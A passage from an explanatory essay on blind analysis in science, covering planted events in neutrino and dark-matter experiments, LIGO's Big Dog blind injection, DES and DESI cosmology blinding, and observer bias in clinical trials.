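- If both have happened, the data held between 1,250 and 1,667 events before the removal, plants included. With anything up to 1,000 plants, the true number could be as low as 250 or as high as 1,667.

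Now suppose that theory predicts 1,100. In the first case, the analysts know that their count is too low, and Klein and Roodman warn that the analysts may then search harder for lost signal events than for extra background. In the second, they know that it is too high and may do the opposite. In the third, they cannot tell whether the true count is above or below the prediction. Klein and Roodman conclude that the visible count then holds no information. That is slightly too strong if the analysts know the limits of the removed fraction, but the range of possible true counts is still too wide to show them which way to adjust the analysis.

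Loer describes the same two safeguards in dark-matter searches. Adding events discourages analysts from inventing cuts until the signal region is empty, while removing events discourages them from loosening a cut that seems to reject too much signal. If a detector's behaviour changes over time, the team should remove whole blocks of data instead of single events.

Shortly before publication, SNO restored the missing events, removed the extra neutrons and repeated the calculation. The flux was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, with a combined statistical and systematic uncertainty of about 0.4 million. The first phase had given 5.09 million, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 million, so the two results agree closely. Both phases used the same detector and could share a fault, but the analysts could not have steered the second result towards the first.

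### Salt in dark-matter detectors

Dark-matter physicists call planted events "salt", a term unrelated to the sodium chloride used at SNO. They usually expect few or no real events, so rejecting a few can change the result. If any odd-looking event might be salt that the cuts should keep, the analyst has less reason to look for an excuse to drop it.

The team running LUX, a detector filled with liquid xenon, planted about 100 false events in its data. A particle that hits liquid xenon produces a flash of light and frees some electrons, which drift upwards and produce a second flash when they reach the gas above. *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) describes how the team took flashes from calibration data it had set aside and paired them to resemble dark matter events. One person guarded the list of planted events and, when the analysis was complete, identified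 those that remained in the data.

Although the LUX analysts worked with open data, they identified two groups of faulty events only after the salt had been removed, according to *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (2016). In these events, the two flashes came from unrelated causes and the first had an abnormal shape. The team added two cuts after unblinding, tuned them only on calibration data and disclosed them in the paper.

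CDMSlite adopted the method for its third run, but had to build its fake events differently because its calibration data differed subtly from its search data. Loer explains that the team fitted standard pulse shapes to calibration events, scaled them to a new energy and added them to stretches of real detector noise. The team also had to replace real events instead of inserting new ones, because the data format numbered every event in sequence. They spread the salt evenly over time, which also makes a tight cluster of events, like the one in the second run, unlikely to be salt.

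*Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) reports that the team replaced 393 events with fakes, 105 of which were still in the signal region after all cuts. The team had aimed for a false signal one to three times as large as the limit it expected to set. Replacing events also discouraged analysts from fitting their cuts too closely to the data they could see, because they knew an unknown number of real events would return at the end.

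LUX's successor, LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), a detector with seven tonnes of liquid xenon deep underground in South Dakota, uses far less salt. In *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering*, Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues (2025) report a search of data from March 2023 to April 2025. Throughout this period, the team planted events that resembled heavy dark matter, and for the last 59% of the data it also planted imitations of the faint recoils that boron-8 neutrinos cause. It chose the rate so that, with 90% probability, between zero and three planted events would survive the cuts. The analysts learned the number and type of planted events only after they had finalised the analysis. One had passed every cut, and removing it left 19 events.

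Those 19 events showed no sign of dark matter. The team expected only 6.6 from chance pairings of unrelated flashes, and neutrinos from the Sun explain the rest. If no dark matter is present, the evidence for these neutrinos reaches 4.5 standard deviations, the strongest so far from a xenon detector.

So little salt could not hide a signal of this size. The analysts had 20 events before the reveal, and even if three had been fake, the remaining 17 would still be well above 6.6. In a talk on LZ, Szydagis (2026) explains that the team matches the amount of salt to the random fluctuation it expects in the number of events. That blurs the count by about as much as chance does and leaves analysts unsure whether any particular event is real. SNO needed much more salt because its team wanted to hide the size of a signal they already knew was there.

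### The Big Dog

In 2010 physicists planted a signal for a different reason, to find out whether a large collaboration would recognise a discovery and handle it properly. LIGO has two detectors in the United States, at Hanford in Washington and Livingston in Louisiana. It searches for gravitational waves, ripples in space that slightly change the distance between mirrors kilometres apart. Nobody had yet detected one directly. LIGO and its partner Virgo, in Italy, agreed that a few members could secretly move the mirrors to imitate a wave. They could do this once, several times or never, and would put the details in a sealed envelope. *Certainty is a contact sport*, a blog post that quotes the journalist Nicola Twilley, adds that everyone knew who the four people were. The collaboration's spokeswoman, Gabriela González, recalled that "we didn't know what, when, or whether".

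According to LIGO's own account, the software picked up a strong signal on 16 September 2010, within about a minute of its arrival. The signal's frequency rose as physicists expect when two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. The scientists on duty knew it could have been planted but treated it as real. They called it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. They alerted four groups with robotic telescopes and the Swift X-ray satellite. Preliminary searches of the images found no afterglow.

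Over the following months, teams looked for explanations other than a gravitational wave for the signal, which was strong in both LIGO detectors and weaker in Virgo. They calculated that detector noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, and they found no plausible fault that could have affected detectors thousands of kilometres apart. Other teams estimated the masses and position of the two objects. The collaborations wrote a paper announcing evidence for the first direct detection, along with two supporting papers, and prepared the data and educational material for release. An independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce.

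Moments later, on 14 March 2011, Jay Marx opened the envelope at a meeting in Arcadia, California, before 300 people in person and 100 by video link. The Big Dog was a planted signal, and the approved paper had not been sent out.

Opening the envelope also revealed mistakes by the people who planted the signal. They had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole outside Canis Major, but the analysts had found two black holes inside it. Within hours the collaboration traced the difference to old injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error at one detector. After accounting for both faults, the analysts recovered the correct properties.

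The exercise tested every step from the detectors' mirrors to the vote on the paper, including how hundreds of people would agree on a standard of evidence. Slides from a 2017 LIGO talk argue that the possibility of a fake also reduced confirmation bias, because it gave even the keenest believer a reason to doubt the signal. The same slides joke that people might instead assume a signal is probably fake and go back to bed. Six months of intensive work was a lot to spend on a fake, but the members approved the paper while they still thought the signal might be real.

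The Big Dog was one strong signal, so we can't infer much from it about how often LIGO would have missed a weaker one. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier exercise in which a planted signal happened to coincide with strong ground vibrations at Livingston. The team's quality rules rejected that stretch of data, so the signal never reached the main list of candidates. The team would normally have searched the rejected data for strong candidates next, but somebody revealed the details of the planted signals first, so that step could not be tested blind.

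### Ruling out a plant in 2015

The strong signal that reached LIGO on 14 September 2015 was the first direct detection of a gravitational wave, but LIGO's members again had to ask whether it had been planted. Keith Riles, a physicist at the University of Michigan, recalls a conference call on which Mike Landry announced that the blind-injection team had definitely made no injections. Alan Weinstein slowly asked Landry to confirm that this was not a blind injection, and Landry did. Riles realised that they had "entered uncharted territory".

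This time the team asked whether the signal had been planted before a paper was approved. LIGO therefore did not rehearse its decision process a second time, but scientists would hardly have wanted to spend months on a historic signal while someone else knew whether it was real. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) reports that the team afterwards openly injected imitations of this signal and a later one to check its instruments and software. Open injections can expose a faulty measurement, but they do not test whether people would notice an unexpected signal.

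### What plants need in order to work

A team can plant events to hide a count, as SNO did, or to test whether reviewers notice them, as LIGO did. Both uses fail if people can tell the planted events from real ones. Analysts who recognise the fakes can subtract them and recover the count. If reviewers recognise them by some flaw in their construction, the test overstates how well the reviewers detect real signals. A team also has to know what a real signal looks like before it can imitate one. Loer reports that the physicists behind CDMSlite planned to start their next experiment without salt, because they did not yet understand its new detectors well enough. They planned instead to develop the analysis on 25% of the data and then discard that part.

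The two uses need different numbers of plants. To hide a count, the unknown number must vary enough to cover the answers that analysts might hope for, although Loer found no standard recipe for choosing it. To measure how often reviewers miss something, a team needs many plants. If reviewers miss a fraction p of them, the chance that they catch all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect score therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above

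$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This limit is 95% with one planted signal, 14% with 20, and 5% with 60. The same arithmetic applies when people check AI output for planted errors.

Whatever the purpose, somebody has to keep a complete record of the planted signals. LIGO's record had a gap, as *GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researchers searched old LIGO data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. Noise would imitate such a signal less than once in a billion years. Nobody had seen the signal before because only the Livingston detector had been running, and the software of the time could not search data from a single detector.

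They had left out every injection on the public lists and checked LIGO's internal records for others. But the spectrogram showed a sudden burst of noise at exactly the moment of the merger, which made them suspicious. They examined the signals that LIGO had sent to the mirrors and found the false wave in the channel that the blind-injection team used. It was a badly made injection that nobody had documented. Outsiders could not have confirmed this, because LIGO does not publish that channel.

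Forgetting about a planted signal would do even more damage in a search where the whole result can be a single event. *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (2026) discusses a newer LZ search at higher energies that found one candidate, at about 248 keV. Physicists are already working out which particles could have caused it, although one candidate is not evidence of dark matter.

ADMX searches for axions, very light hypothetical particles that would show up as a faint radio signal. The team injects false signals through a spare antenna, about four for every 10 MHz it scans. One member, the "Blindness Czar", chooses the frequencies. Each injection is stored automatically in a database that the others do not look at, and the Czar also records in a spreadsheet when the team revealed it and whether the search had found it. The team learns about most of the false signals after it has listed its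 candidates, but learns about a few rarer ones only just before it changes the magnetic field for a final test. It then has to scan the frequencies of the false signals again, since one could have hidden a real axion.

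## Changing the analysis after the result is revealed: the Dark Energy Survey

The teams described so far each had to hide one number or one count of events. A galaxy survey is harder to blind because cosmologists derive their answer from hundreds of measurements at once. If they disguise only some of these, the measurements become inconsistent with each other and the data look faulty.

The Dark Energy Survey (DES) photographed 5,000 square degrees of the southern sky over six years. Cosmologists use the images to measure the positions and shapes of galaxies. The gravity of foreground matter bends the light of more distant galaxies and slightly distorts their apparent shapes. This effect, called weak lensing, lets cosmologists infer how matter, including dark matter, is distributed. DES combines three kinds of correlation: between the positions of foreground galaxies, between the shapes of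 background galaxies, and between the positions of foreground galaxies and the shapes of background ones.

The team especially wanted to hide two quantities, σ8 and w. σ8 measures how clumpy matter is. w describes dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, and equals −1 if the density of dark energy never changes, as the standard model of cosmology assumes. The first year of DES data had suggested a slightly lower σ8 than the one inferred from the Planck satellite's observations of the early universe. The analysts of the first three years of data (Year 3) therefore had two values they might steer their results towards.

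### Disguising hundreds of numbers at once

In Year 1 the team shifted the final values before displaying them, much as KTeV had done with its secret constant. Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, considered this inadequate because somebody could forget to apply the shift, and anyone who plotted a theoretical curve over the measured correlations could see roughly which values fitted.

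For Year 3 they proposed disguising the correlations themselves. Cosmologists already have software that predicts every correlation for any given set of values, or cosmology. Muir and colleagues use it to make two predictions, one for a known reference cosmology Θ_ref and one for the same cosmology with a secret shift ΔΘ. They add the difference to the data:

$$d_i(\text{shown}) = d_i(\text{measured}) + d_i(\Theta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta\Theta) - d_i(\Theta_{\text{ref}})$$

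Here i labels the measurements, and their tests used 457 of them. An invented example with two measurements shows why this works. Suppose theory predicts A = 100 × σ8 and B = 50 × σ8, the true σ8 is 0.80, and the secret shift is +0.05. The program then adds 5 to A and 2.5 to B.

| Measurement | Measured | σ8 implied | Shown | σ8 implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.80 | 85 | 0.85 |
| B, no fault | 40 | 0.80 | 42.5 | 0.85 |
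| B, with a fault | 44 | 0.88 | 46.5 | 0.93 |

The analysts see a false σ8, but sound measurements still agree with each other, and a faulty one still disagrees by the same amount. If the program had shifted only A, B would have looked wrong even if it was sound.

The predictions in this example are straight lines, but real predictions curve, so the disguised data may not fit any cosmology perfectly. The mismatch grows with the size of the secret shift and with the distance between the reference cosmology and the true one. Muir and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated data sets, with shifts of up to 0.12 in σ8 and 0.5 in w. They would accept an increase in chi-squared of up to 30, about the size of its random variation for this much data. The increase stayed well below 30 in all 100 cases. In a harsher test, it exceeded 30 in four out of 100 cases, but only where the true values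 were implausibly far from the reference.

The method still relies on trust. An analyst with the code could feed it a list of zeros and read the shift from the output, and Muir and colleagues say they are not proposing a "foolproof cryptographic system". They wanted to prevent accidents and temptation. A script applied the shift automatically whenever somebody measured the correlations, and the team could see the true values only by repeating the whole calculation on the original data.

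### Moving the galaxies

Muir and colleagues could not find a way to disguise the DES catalogue itself while keeping all three kinds of correlation valid. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration, which aims to map about 40 million galaxies and quasars in three dimensions, does disguise its catalogue. The instrument measures each galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe, and cosmologists convert redshifts into distances by assuming a cosmological model.

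DESI's main tool is a natural ruler. Sound waves in the early universe left slightly more pairs of galaxies at one separation than at others. By measuring how large this separation appears at different distances, cosmologists can reconstruct how fast the universe expanded at different times and test whether dark energy has changed.

Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme*, describe how the disguise changes the ruler. A program converts each redshift z into a distance D using a secret cosmology, then finds the redshift z′ that would give the same distance in the reference cosmology:

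$$D(z';\ \text{reference}) = D(z;\ \text{secret})$$

The analysts receive only z′. Suppose a galaxy's real redshift corresponds to 9,800 million light years in the reference cosmology and 10,000 million in the secret one. When the analysts apply the reference cosmology to z′, they will calculate 10,000 million. Galaxies side by side at that distance will seem about 2% farther apart, and the ruler will seem about 2% longer.

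The program doesn't change the galaxies' positions on the sky, because the images DESI used to choose its targets already show them. Galaxies fall towards dense regions, which slightly alters their redshifts. To hide how fast structure grows, the program also estimates this effect, subtracts it and adds it back at a different strength. Finally, it gives the galaxies weights that imitate a particular kind of irregularity in the early universe.

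For the first data release, the team listed 1,000 random pairs of dark-energy values, restricted so that the ruler would change by less than 3%, roughly the precision of earlier measurements. According to *DESI 2024 II* (2024), the program picked a row of the list at random when it first built the catalogues. The team used the same row for every type of galaxy.

To check that the disguise did not harm the analysis, Andrade and colleagues applied 16 different disguises to a simulated catalogue whose true cosmology they knew, and tested whether the analysis recovered the expected shifts. For one sample of luminous red galaxies, the overall size of the ruler was 0% to 1.2% larger than expected, with an uncertainty of about 1.3%.

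Real data can have faults that a simulation lacks, but the team could not compare the real catalogue before and after blinding without revealing the answer. Andrade and colleagues therefore added a second layer of blinding on top of the secret one. They knew its values and could add or remove it freely. It shifted the results broadly as expected, and five variations on the standard analysis mostly agreed with it to within one standard deviation. DESI used the same scheme for its second release. *Validation of the DESI DR2 Measurements of Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) reports that the ruler measurements stayed blinded until the team had settled the systematic uncertainties as well.

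### What DES changed in Year 3

DES published about 30 papers on its Year 3 analysis, most with the same main title. The main paper, *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2021), sets out what the team had fixed before unblinding. In this analysis, the standard model of cosmology had 31 adjustable quantities. Six were cosmological, and the others described things such as errors in the estimated distances. The team had checked the whole procedure on 18 simulated universes.

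The team had also required a p-value above 0.01 on every test of whether the data fitted the model or whether two parts of the data agreed. A p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if nothing is wrong.

The survey had two alternative samples of foreground galaxies, with less than 20% overlap. The redMaGiC sample consisted of red galaxies whose distances are comparatively easy to estimate from images. The MagLim sample contained more galaxies and reached farther, but their distances were less certain.

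The redMaGiC sample passed every test the team had required. After unblinding it, however, the team noticed that the galaxies clustered too strongly relative to the lensing around them. A companion paper on clustering, also called *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2021), explains that the team devised additional tests and applied them to MagLim while that sample was still blinded. MagLim's clustering and lensing appeared to agree once it was unblinded, so the team made it the main sample.

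A second problem then appeared in MagLim, which the companion paper on this sample, *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2021), describes. To judge a fit, cosmologists need a covariance matrix, a table of how large the random errors should be and how they are related. These errors depend partly on how strongly galaxies cluster, and the unblinded result showed weaker clustering than the team had assumed. When the team updated the matrix, the expected errors in the clustering measurements at large separations shrank by about half. Data that had passed the test now failed badly, with a p-value of about 0.0005 in the main paper.

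The team traced the failure to the two most distant of MagLim's six distance groups. In each group, clustering and lensing should imply the same relation between galaxies and matter, so the ratio of the two estimates should be within about a percent of 1. It was 0.77 ± 0.10 in the fifth group and 0.54 ± 0.07 in the sixth. The team dropped both groups. The table gives the p-values for redMaGiC and the four remaining MagLim groups.

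| Test | redMaGiC | MagLim, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between background shapes fit the model | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Clustering and lensing around foreground galaxies fit the model | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| These two parts of the data agree | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| All the data fit the model | 0.02 | 0.04 |

All of these are above 0.01, though several only slightly. Both samples would have failed with a threshold of 0.05, so the outcome depended heavily on a number that the team had to choose before it saw the results. A higher threshold catches more flawed data but also rejects more sound data.

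The main paper discloses both revisions in its conclusions, explains them in the text and discusses them further in an appendix. It also reports that the team never found a clear cause. For the distant MagLim groups, errors in the estimated distances are a plausible cause, because few galaxies that far away have precisely measured distances. For redMaGiC, a companion paper on distances, *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2020), found this explanation unlikely. Neither a more flexible description of the distance errors nor leaving out the most uncertain group removed the disagreement.

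DES also reported that dropping the two groups moved its estimates of the clumpiness of matter and its average density by about half a standard deviation each. The shifts were much smaller after the team added the correlations between the shapes of background galaxies. The two foreground samples gave consistent cosmological results, and DES concluded that its final result agreed with Planck's under the standard cosmological model.

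### Is the result still blind?

On a strict view, an analysis is no longer fully blind if the team changes it after unblinding. The DES cosmologists knew their results when they chose a different main sample and decided which groups to drop. They had agreed in advance to look for faults if no model reached a p-value of 0.01, but they chose the remedy afterwards. For example, they could have kept all six groups and allowed for the mismatch with an extra adjustable quantity, which might have changed the result slightly.

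Klein and Roodman answer that a team should not publish a result it knows to be wrong just to keep the analysis blind. They accept changes after unblinding as long as the team describes them. They are surely right about outright mistakes, such as a sign error. Their advice is less helpful when the data look odd and nobody knows why, because a team is more likely to investigate an oddity when it dislikes the result.

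*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (Lyons, 2016) sets a stricter standard, an "unwritten rule" that nothing should change after unblinding unless people would think you stupid for leaving it alone. Its example is a dark matter search in which every candidate event occurs at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. No physicist would publish that as a discovery, even if it followed from the frozen procedure.

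The two distant MagLim groups come close to this standard. The model fitted them so poorly that a mismatch this large should occur only about once in 2,000 attempts, and the team writes that it would very likely have dropped both groups before unblinding if it had used the better covariance matrix. The switch from redMaGiC is harder to defend under Lyons's rule, because that sample had passed all the agreed tests. Lyons also advises a collaboration with several analyses of the same data to decide beforehand how it will present the result, and DES revised such a decision after seeing one of the results. But the switch had little effect on the cosmological results, and readers can check this because DES published both versions.

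The disclosure is useful because it includes the size of the effect. If the team had said only that it changed its sample after unblinding, readers would have known that bias was possible but could not have judged how large it could be. LUX's two late cuts were easier to accept because the LUX team tuned them only on calibration data instead, which limited its freedom to choose a convenient result.

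Later teams have written rules for this situation in advance. *Lensing Without Borders* (2025), which combines DESI's galaxies with lensing measurements from other surveys, required the data to pass a series of checks before unblinding. The team calculated that noise alone would make at least one check fail about 3% of the time among 15 checks of one kind, and about 10% of the time among 60 of another. It also required the paper to identify any analysis added after unblinding. The more analyses a team adds, the more likely one of them is to show something striking by chance, and readers can allow for this only if they know which ones were added later.

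### Does blinding make errors harder to find?

Golub objected to blind analysis because physicists often discover a fault when a result looks strange, and they can't notice this if they can't see the result. The surveys provide evidence for and against this objection.

The redMaGiC problem is weak evidence for his view. Muir and colleagues designed their blinding method to preserve disagreements between different parts of the data, so the mismatch should have been detectable before unblinding. The team missed it because the agreed tests were not sensitive enough. A longer list of tests could have caught it, and the team did extend its list before unblinding MagLim.

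The MagLim problem supports Golub more strongly. The covariance matrix depended on how strongly the galaxies cluster, and blinding altered the measured clustering. The team could not calculate the matrix from the true value before unblinding, so a poor fit looked acceptable. One remedy would be to run the test on the blinded data with several matrices that cover the plausible range of clustering, and to require a pass with each.

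Blinding can also create false signs of a fault. In *Lensing Without Borders*, disguising the data could make one lensing survey's measurements too high relative to another's. DES had deeper images of its part of the sky, so if blinding shifted its measurements upwards, lensing would seem to get stronger with image depth, a trend that normally reveals a fault. The team had to inspect these cases by eye and check that the trend did not appear within any single survey.

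A test for faults is also limited by what it assumes about the universe. Muir and colleagues point out that cosmologists discovered dark energy because observations of exploding stars did not fit a model without it. A blinded team that allowed only models without dark energy would have seen the mismatch as a failed test and might have looked for a fault in the instrument. But an unblinded team could have made the same mistake, because it would also have had to consider a new model before it could recognise the discovery. Teams can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which models they will allow.

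A blind analysis also usually takes longer, according to Lyons. Muir and colleagues agree that their method adds work, because the team has to repeat its slowest calculations after unblinding. They see some benefit in the delay, since it forces busy people to stop and consider whether the analysis is ready.

### Blinding compared with preregistration

A psychology experiment compared blind analysis with preregistration, in which a team publishes its plan before it sees any data. Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) describe the experiment in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*.

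In that project, 120 teams analysed the same data on more than 10,000 people from 24 countries. They tested whether religious people report greater well-being, and whether this depends on how normal religion is in their country. The organisers assigned 61 teams to preregister their analysis. The other 59 developed theirs on an altered version of the data and received the real data afterwards.

The blinded teams deviated from their plans less often, and when they did, they changed fewer aspects. The results on how often teams deviated were about 71 times as likely if blinding reduces deviations as if it makes no difference, which is strong evidence for an effect. This fits the argument in *Flexible Yet Fair* that blind analysts can deal with practical problems before unblinding.

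Blinding did not save time, although Sarafoglou and colleagues had also expected it to, since teams using it did not have to write a full preregistration. The results were about 13 times as likely if blinding and preregistration take equally long as if they differ. The experiment measured how closely teams kept to their plans and how much time they spent, so it cannot show which method leads to less biased answers.

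## The same patients judged by blinded and unblinded assessors

Some trials measure the bias of outcome assessors directly, by having blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. An often-cited example is a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, described in *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001; first published in 1994). The trial had three groups of patients. The first received the drug cyclophosphamide through a drip and the steroid prednisone. The second took both drugs and had weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine replaces the liquid part of the blood. The third had a sham exchange and placebos. At every assessment, two neurologists examined each patient, and only one of them knew which group the patient was in.

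The blinded neurologists found neither treatment better than the placebo. The unblinded neurologists' scores showed a significant benefit for the plasma exchange group at 6, 12 and 24 months, and the trial would have reported that benefit if it had relied on those scores alone.

Both neurologists saw the same patients in the same condition, so if one group started out healthier or received better care, that affected both sets of scores equally. A strict neurologist would mark down all three groups, leaving the differences between the groups much the same. The main remaining explanation for a gap between the two sets of results is that one neurologist knew which treatment each patient was receiving.

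### Two reviews of trials with both kinds of assessor

The bias in the Canadian trial appeared for only one of the two treatments, and not consistently over time. To find out what is typical, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, looked for every randomised trial in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They found 25. Only six had published both sets of results in a usable form, but by writing to the researchers and searching US Food and Drug Administration files they obtained figures for 21 trials with 4,391 patients. To guard against their own expectations, the people who scored most of the trials for possible flaws worked from copies in which a colleague had blanked out the comparison between the two kinds of assessor.

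The review measures each treatment's effect with an odds ratio. The odds of failure are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it succeeded. Dividing the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group gives the odds ratio, and a value below 1 favours the treatment. The bias is then

$$\text{ratio of odds ratios} = \frac{\text{odds ratio from unblinded assessors}}{\text{odds ratio from blinded assessors}}$$

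A value below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The average was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. For example, they would turn a blinded odds ratio of 0.80 into about 0.51. The exaggeration was smaller, at 22%, when the effect was expressed as a ratio of risks.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, made the same comparison for outcomes scored on a scale, such as the severity of Parkinson's disease. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, the blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely patients' scores vary. The unblinded assessors found 0.23 more (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40), which exaggerated the benefit by about 68% (interval 14% to 230%).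 The percentage also depends on how well the treatment works. An extra 0.23 would inflate a large effect of 0.8 by 29% and a small effect of 0.2 by 115%.

The two results are consistent, since a standard conversion turns 0.23 standard deviations into a ratio of odds ratios of about 0.66. But seven trials, including the Canadian one, appear in both reviews, so the second is only partly an independent check on the first.

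The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across the 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes. In one, which compared a new tablet for an eye infection with the established drip, the unblinded assessors strongly favoured the drip. Conscientious assessors may also overcompensate for the bias they expect in themselves. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore warn against using the average to correct the result of any single trial.

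Some of the measured bias may come from differences in how the assessors examined patients rather than from the lack of blinding. Unblinded assessors often examined the patient in person, while blinded ones judged a photograph or video, which may not show every real improvement. In the review of measurement scales, the gap averaged 0.30 standard deviations in the ten trials where the two assessors used different methods. It averaged 0.09 in the six trials where they used the same method, with a confidence interval that included zero. Trials with yes-or-no outcomes showed little sign of this pattern, but only five of them used the same method for both assessors.

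The kind of treatment may matter too. The gap was largest in trials of fillers for facial wrinkles and of laser treatment for angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart). In the nine trials outside these fields and Parkinson's disease, the gap averaged 0.06, and the true value could easily be zero.

### How assessors can agree and still be biased

In the 12 trials with yes-or-no outcomes and data on agreement, the blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. They disagreed more often about treated patients (28%) than about controls (16%). Yet changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients (two or three people per trial) would have removed the difference between their estimates of the treatment's effect.

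A hypothetical trial of 100 treated patients and 100 controls, with the rates of disagreement just given, shows how this is possible.

| Verdict | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Both assessors record failure | 12 | 22 |
| Only the blinded assessor records failure | 18 | 8 |
| Only the unblinded assessor records failure | 10 | 8 |
| Both assessors record success | 60 | 62 |
| Failures according to the blinded assessor | 30 | 30 |
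| Failures according to the unblinded assessor | 22 | 30 |

The blinded assessor finds 30 failures in each group, so the odds ratio is 1 and the treatment shows no effect. The unblinded assessor finds 22 failures in the treated group and 30 in the control group, which gives an odds ratio of (22/78) ÷ (30/70), or about 0.66. The two assessors agree on 156 of the 200 patients, or 78%.

The assessors disagree about 44 patients, but most of these disagreements cancel out. Among the controls, eight go each way. Among the treated patients, 18 favour the treatment and ten go against it, and this surplus of eight produces the entire false benefit. If those 28 disagreements had split evenly, there would have been no bias, but the assessors would still have agreed on 78% of patients, so the rate of agreement does not show whether there is bias.

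In the real trials, the unblinded assessors were more lenient toward both groups, recording 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among controls and 35% fewer among treated patients. Only the extra leniency toward treated patients biases the estimated effect.

Small numbers also make any single trial hard to interpret. For the Canadian trial, the best-known case of assessor bias, Hróbjartsson and colleagues combined the two active treatments and counted the patients whose disability had worsened by at least one point after 12 months. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.81, with an interval of 0.40 to 1.61, so the result is compatible with no bias (a ratio of 1). Reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have brought the ratio to 1.

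Training assessors until they score patients consistently does not solve the problem either, because people who share a hope can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. The largest bias in the review of measurement scales came from a trial of a wrinkle filler. Earlier tests of the scale had shown excellent agreement between observers, with a coefficient of 0.87 out of a possible 1. Yet the doctors who had given the injections found a benefit of 1.57 standard deviations, while blinded colleagues who judged photographs found 0.47.

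### The 2020 comparison between trials

If unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits this much, trials that use them should on average report larger benefits than blinded trials of the same treatment. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, using 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials on the same question. The meta-analyses came from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and each included both blinded and unblinded trials. The team compared the two kinds of trial within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences.

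Earlier studies often compared trials described as "double blind" with all others, although researchers use that term in different ways. Moustgaard and colleagues instead separated the effects of blinding patients, clinicians and outcome assessors. Each credible interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true average, given the data and the statistical model.

| Who was or was not blinded | Outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% credible interval |
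|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 18 (132) | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Patients | Judged by blinded observers | 14 (95) | 0.98 | 0.69 to 1.39 |
| Clinicians | Their own decisions, such as readmission | 29 (173) | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Clinicians | Judged by blinded patients or observers | 13 (91) | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.45 |
| Outcome assessors | Subjective | 46 (397) | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

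None of these averages shows a clear effect. For outcome assessors, the ratio was 0.94 where the outcome needed little judgement, 1.05 where it needed a moderate amount and 1.10 where it needed a lot. Assessor bias should produce the opposite order, but the intervals are wide enough for chance to explain the order observed. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep using blinding and that other researchers repeat the study.

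The two kinds of evidence had disagreed before. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) combined four earlier comparisons between trials and found a ratio of 1.01 for assessor blinding, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.13. It compared this with results from trials that used both kinds of assessor, including a third group of trials that measured the time until an event. In that group, unblinded assessors again favoured the treatment, with a ratio of 0.73 on a similar scale. The four earlier comparisons mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, which leave little room for bias, but this cannot fully explain the disagreement because Moustgaard and colleagues looked at subjective outcomes separately and still found 1.01.

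### Why the results differ

Imprecision explains part of the gap. The 2020 interval for assessors, 0.86 to 1.18, excludes the earlier average of 0.64, but that average has a wide interval that reaches 0.96. A true ratio of about 0.9 would fit both studies and would mean that assessor bias is real but much smaller on average than 36%.

Imprecision alone does not explain why the two studies' results differ for patients. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a 2021 review, cites evidence that patients who know their treatment exaggerate its benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, and by more in trials of invasive procedures. That corresponds to a ratio of odds ratios of about 0.36, far outside the other study's wide interval of 0.61 to 1.34. The two studies must differ in the trials they included or in some other respect.

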